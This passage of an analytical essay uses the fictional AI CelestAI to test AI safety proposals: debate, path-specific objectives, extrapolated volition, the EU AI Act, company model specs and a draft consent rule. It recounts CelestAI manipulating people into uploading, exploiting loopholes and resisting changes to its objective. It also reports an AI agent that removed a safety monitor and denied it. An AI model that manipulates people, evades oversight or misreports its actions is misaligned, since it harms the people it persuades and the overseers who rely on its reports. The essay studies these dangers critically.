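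"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

People are harder to model than such a program, but debate has helped them too. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. Those who followed a debate between two AI models, each quoting from the story, answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had no help. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Accuracy was about 10% higher overall with two opposing AI advisers than with one, but sceptics, who most needed to change their minds, gained only about 5%, compared with about 15% for people with mainstream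 beliefs.

The style of an argument may matter as well as its content. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a content plan fixed the evidence, position and conclusion of a debater's speech, while a separate style plan controlled how the speech connected them. The paper concludes that cognitive biases are a serious weakness of debate. Even if an advocate corrected every false statement CelestAI made, CelestAI could still win consent through its phrasing.

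Hanna might not need an advocate as powerful as CelestAI. In the original theory, an honest debater might have to do an impossible amount of computing to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which the number of steps the honest side needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that might mean 50², or 2,500, steps against 2^50, which is about a quadrillion. But the result applies to computations in which a judge can check a disputed step, and nobody knows how to break "Would Nora be glad she uploaded?" into such steps.

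Even a good debate leaves some errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) uses debate to argue that an AI doing research inside a company wouldn't sabotage it. One of the four claims the argument rests on is that the setting tolerates some errors. Nora's decision doesn't, because she can't repeat her upload the way a company can repeat a failed experiment. If people deciding about uploading were right as often as Khan's readers, 12 in 100 would still choose wrongly.

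An advocate would have told David who was speaking for Butterscotch, and told Nora whether CelestAI had changed her trial. It could do little for the last residents of an emptying town, because it would have to admit that the electrician had gone. If it were rewarded for every refusal, it would also have a reason to frighten dying people out of uploading. And CelestAI tries hard to stop anyone building a rival AI, so Hanna would have to forbid it to interfere with an AI advocate.

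### Removing the reason to persuade

Even with all these safeguards, CelestAI still wants a yes. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt suggest a way to remove such a motive in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They start from a causal diagram like the one that showed CelestAI's incentive to influence David. Nora's diagram has the same path, from what CelestAI says, through her decision, to CelestAI's score.

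*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether an agent has an incentive to control something. Suppose CelestAI could choose its effect on Nora's decision separately from everything else its words do. If that choice would change its score, it has an incentive to control her decision. The paper also proves that an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if a causal path leads from the agent's choice through that outcome to its score.

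Hanna has to keep the path in the world, because uploading ought to depend on what Nora decides, but she can leave it out of the scoring. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along approved paths. It treats everything else as having its "natural" value, the value it would have had if the agent had taken some harmless baseline action.

Suppose the baseline is reading out the fixed text, after which Nora would agree 30% of the time. Suppose also that CelestAI scores 100 if Nora is uploaded and 1 if it gives her a pleasant evening.

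| What CelestAI does | Chance that Nora agrees | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out the text | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| Delivers its best sales pitch | 97% | 97 | 30 |
| Chats pleasantly about her day | 35% | 35 + 1 = 36 | 30 + 1 = 31 |

CelestAI chooses the sales pitch under the ordinary score but chats about her day under the path-specific score. The path-specific calculation uses 30% whatever CelestAI says, so the pitch doesn't raise the score.

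This repair would prevent more of the story's abuses than any other. CelestAI would have no reason to get Lars drunk, deepen David's loneliness, let a bomb maim Greg or look for loopholes in the rest of Hanna's rule.

The chat still raises the chance that Nora agrees from 30% to 35%. CelestAI isn't trying to persuade her, but it isn't trying to avoid persuading her either, and a thousand pleasant evenings might raise the chance much further. The method suits things that are unlikely to change without deliberate effort, and a lonely person's attachment to a charming companion probably isn't one of them.

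The choice of baseline matters here as much as it did for coercion. If CelestAI works out Nora's natural decision from the town as it is now, with the power off, she may agree 90% of the time after hearing the text, and that would count as natural under the objective. Hanna would have to apply the objective from the start and to everyone's decisions, including the electrician's. She would also have to get it right the first time, because a CelestAI that already wanted uploads would resist a change that led to fewer of them.

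### What Nora would want if she knew more

LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a proposal for AIs that do what people want and not merely what they say. A version of the entry gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B can work out that a better-informed Fred would ask for box B, and give him that box.

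In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes that converged.

For a single upload, the AI would ask what Nora would choose if she understood everything relevant. This would prevent several of the bad uploads. A sober, well-informed Lars would have refused, and David might have refused had he known that Butterscotch was not yet conscious.

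The usual objection is that a prediction takes the place of consent. A registrar may not marry an absent couple just because a reliable computer has forecast that both would say "I do". The forecast may be correct, but the couple haven't yet used their right to decide.

Hanna could reply that she would require both a spoken yes and a favourable prediction, as she already does before CelestAI alters an uploaded mind. The earlier figures show how little the spoken yes would then contribute as evidence. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time, and CelestAI gets a yes from 99% of people who would benefit and 97% of those who wouldn't. Starting from even odds, someone who gets both a yes and a favourable prediction has a probability of benefiting of

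(0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 0.902.

The prediction alone would give 0.9. Nora's yes still matters because the decision is hers to make, but the machine would provide almost all of her protection from a bad upload.

CelestAI would also have room to choose the answer, because how a fully informed Nora would settle the conflicts among her beliefs may depend on the order in which CelestAI imagines her learning things. The condition that she be "more the people we wished we were" leaves even more room. According to an older LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. The entry lists two main problems, that nobody knows how to program it and that human values may not converge. The second matters less for one person, but different extrapolations of Nora may still end up with different values.

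What Fred says is close to what he wants, and he would agree at once if someone opened the boxes. The more a person would have to change before saying yes, the less a prediction of that yes shows about what the original person wants.

### Would CelestAI break the rules that exist now?

The European Union and several AI companies already have rules on manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some of it since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions for the ban: someone markets or uses an AI system, the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and significant harm results or is likely.

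Under the EU AI Act, as published by the technology consultancy INNOQ, the distortion has to work by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". Secretly giving a man alcohol does that. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, so CelestAI couldn't escape it by denying that it meant to manipulate Lars.

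The harm condition is harder to apply. Destroying a healthy body would normally be an obvious harm, but a court would have to decide whether it still is when a contented copy of the person denies being harmed. The Act also counts harm to "another person or group of persons", so a manipulated electrician's neighbours might have a case even if the electrician didn't.

If CelestAI wins the electrician over by honest argument, the first part of Article 5 doesn't apply, even if the town goes dark. It also doesn't clearly cover letting a sick man die, because that doesn't impair his ability to make an informed decision. A second part bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, so it might protect Rachel. But it also has a harm condition, and she may be better off. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is a weak deterrent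 to CelestAI because it is making money worthless.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, relies less on exact wording than Hanna does. Anthropic generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". The January 2026 version asks Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

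CelestAI breaks the first of these standards with Lars's drink and the second with its slanted account of David's prospects. The disclosure test would restrain it less. CelestAI feels no discomfort when Lars works out that it arranged his terrible month, because by then he can't leave.

Anthropic sees a place for clear rules where errors would do great harm, where judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". All three conditions apply when a machine is trying to persuade someone to agree to irreversible uploading.

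In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that the new version keeps the red line in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) against using the models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy".

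CelestAI would break both the value and the red line, and two of the passages Mowshowitz discusses closely fit its behavior. Under one, the model must not get round a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. That would rule out both CelestAI's reply to Lars that arranging events isn't coercion and its use of Greg to shoot Red Pearl. The other counts against the proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its forecast as "a decision the user has already made".

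The new version is weaker on side effects because a user can now override the requirement to control them, which nobody could do before. A town emptying out is a side effect of many separate uploads, so each person leaving could in principle waive that protection at the expense of the neighbours who stay.

OpenAI's approach differs most from Hanna's design in the goals it gives its models. In March 2026 the company explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to "pursue autonomously". CelestAI pursues little else, though by its own idea of benefit. But a model must also follow its rules, however well they are worded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety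 monitor and then denied it. Hanna has the opposite problem, because CelestAI perfectly follows a badly worded rule.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's concern about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". CelestAI has this capability, but having it doesn't break a rule. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, capability levels mark where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Hofvarpnir would be at fault for releasing CelestAI without those protections.

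The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also classes harmful manipulation as misuse, but CelestAI manipulates people in pursuit of the goal Hanna gave it, without anyone misusing it. The framework covers misaligned systems separately, but the levels in that part concern stealth, situational awareness and AI research.

Google DeepMind's (2026) tests come closer to CelestAI's case. They measured both efficacy, meaning whether manipulation works, and propensity, meaning how readily a model resorts to it. Some participants talked to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and others to a model without those instructions. Hanna never told CelestAI to manipulate anyone, so the test without instructions is the one that might have warned her.

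### A draft rule

Suppose Hanna can start again before she switches CelestAI on, and that uploading will still destroy the body. She might write:

1. CelestAI's score never improves because someone agrees to upload, or because anything makes agreement more likely.
2. CelestAI and the characters it controls never raise the subject. If a person asks about uploading and then declines, only that person may reopen it.
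3. Only a sober adult who can explain the procedure to an independent examiner may agree. For anyone else a court decides, and it may approve an upload only to save the person's life.
4. CelestAI may not lie to anyone. Before agreeing, the person receives a standard written account, CelestAI's prediction for them in particular, and the best case for staying, which an independent advocate prepares.
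5. Agreement doesn't count if the person is seeking relief from an illness, injury or shortage that CelestAI caused or could have relieved in another way.
6. The person must agree twice, a year apart, and have no contact with CelestAI for the last three months. Doctors may shorten both periods for someone who would otherwise die first.
7. If CelestAI predicts that the person would refuse if fully informed, it may not upload them. A prediction that they would agree never replaces their yes.
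8. An unclear case counts as a refusal, and a council of people outside may stop all uploads at any time.

| Clause | Failures it answers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The motive for Lars's drink, David's pitch and Greg's injuries | Pleasant company may still draw people in by accident |
| 2 | Asking every day until someone snaps | Uploaded relatives can raise the subject instead |
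| 3 | Lars and Rachel | The examiner may want everyone to upload |
| 4 | Butterscotch, the rigged trial and the change to Lars's tastes | Nobody can tell the person whether the pony will really be them |
| 5 | Red Pearl, the man who dies without help and the emptying town | Outsiders may be unable to trace what CelestAI caused |
| 6 | A yes given in a bad moment, and persuasion that fades | Some persuasion lasts longer than a year |
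| 7 | People who pass every other check but would be sorry | The protection is only as good as CelestAI's prediction |
| 8 | Loopholes in the wording | CelestAI may decide that a doubtful case is clear |

A woman dying of an incurable cancer would qualify fairly quickly. Her doctor tells her that uploading exists, an examiner finds that she understands it, and she has a few days away from CelestAI with the written account and the advocate's case for staying. Lars would fail on the first evening. David could still upload out of loneliness, which clause 5 doesn't cover, but he would know the truth about Butterscotch and would have to wait a year, during which he might meet someone.

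Under this rule, a healthy person who would have loved pony life loses a year of it, and a few will die in accidents while they wait. Clause 2 will keep some people from ever asking. These harms seem acceptable when the alternative is to rely on consent that CelestAI can get from almost anyone.

The rule can still fail because it depends on people whom CelestAI hasn't influenced. Examiners, advocates, judges, doctors and the council must all be independent of it, yet they play the same game as everyone else and have friends inside. CelestAI has no reason to win them over if clause 1 works, but if clause 1 has a flaw, it will talk to them first, and once they are won over the other clauses will fail too.

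Even uploads with honest consent reduce the number of people left to examine later cases. Suppose the last man on Earth has an illness that even CelestAI can't cure, and after years of thought he changes his mind and agrees to upload. He is sober, well informed and sincere. But nobody is left to examine him, so his case counts as unclear, and CelestAI has to let him die.
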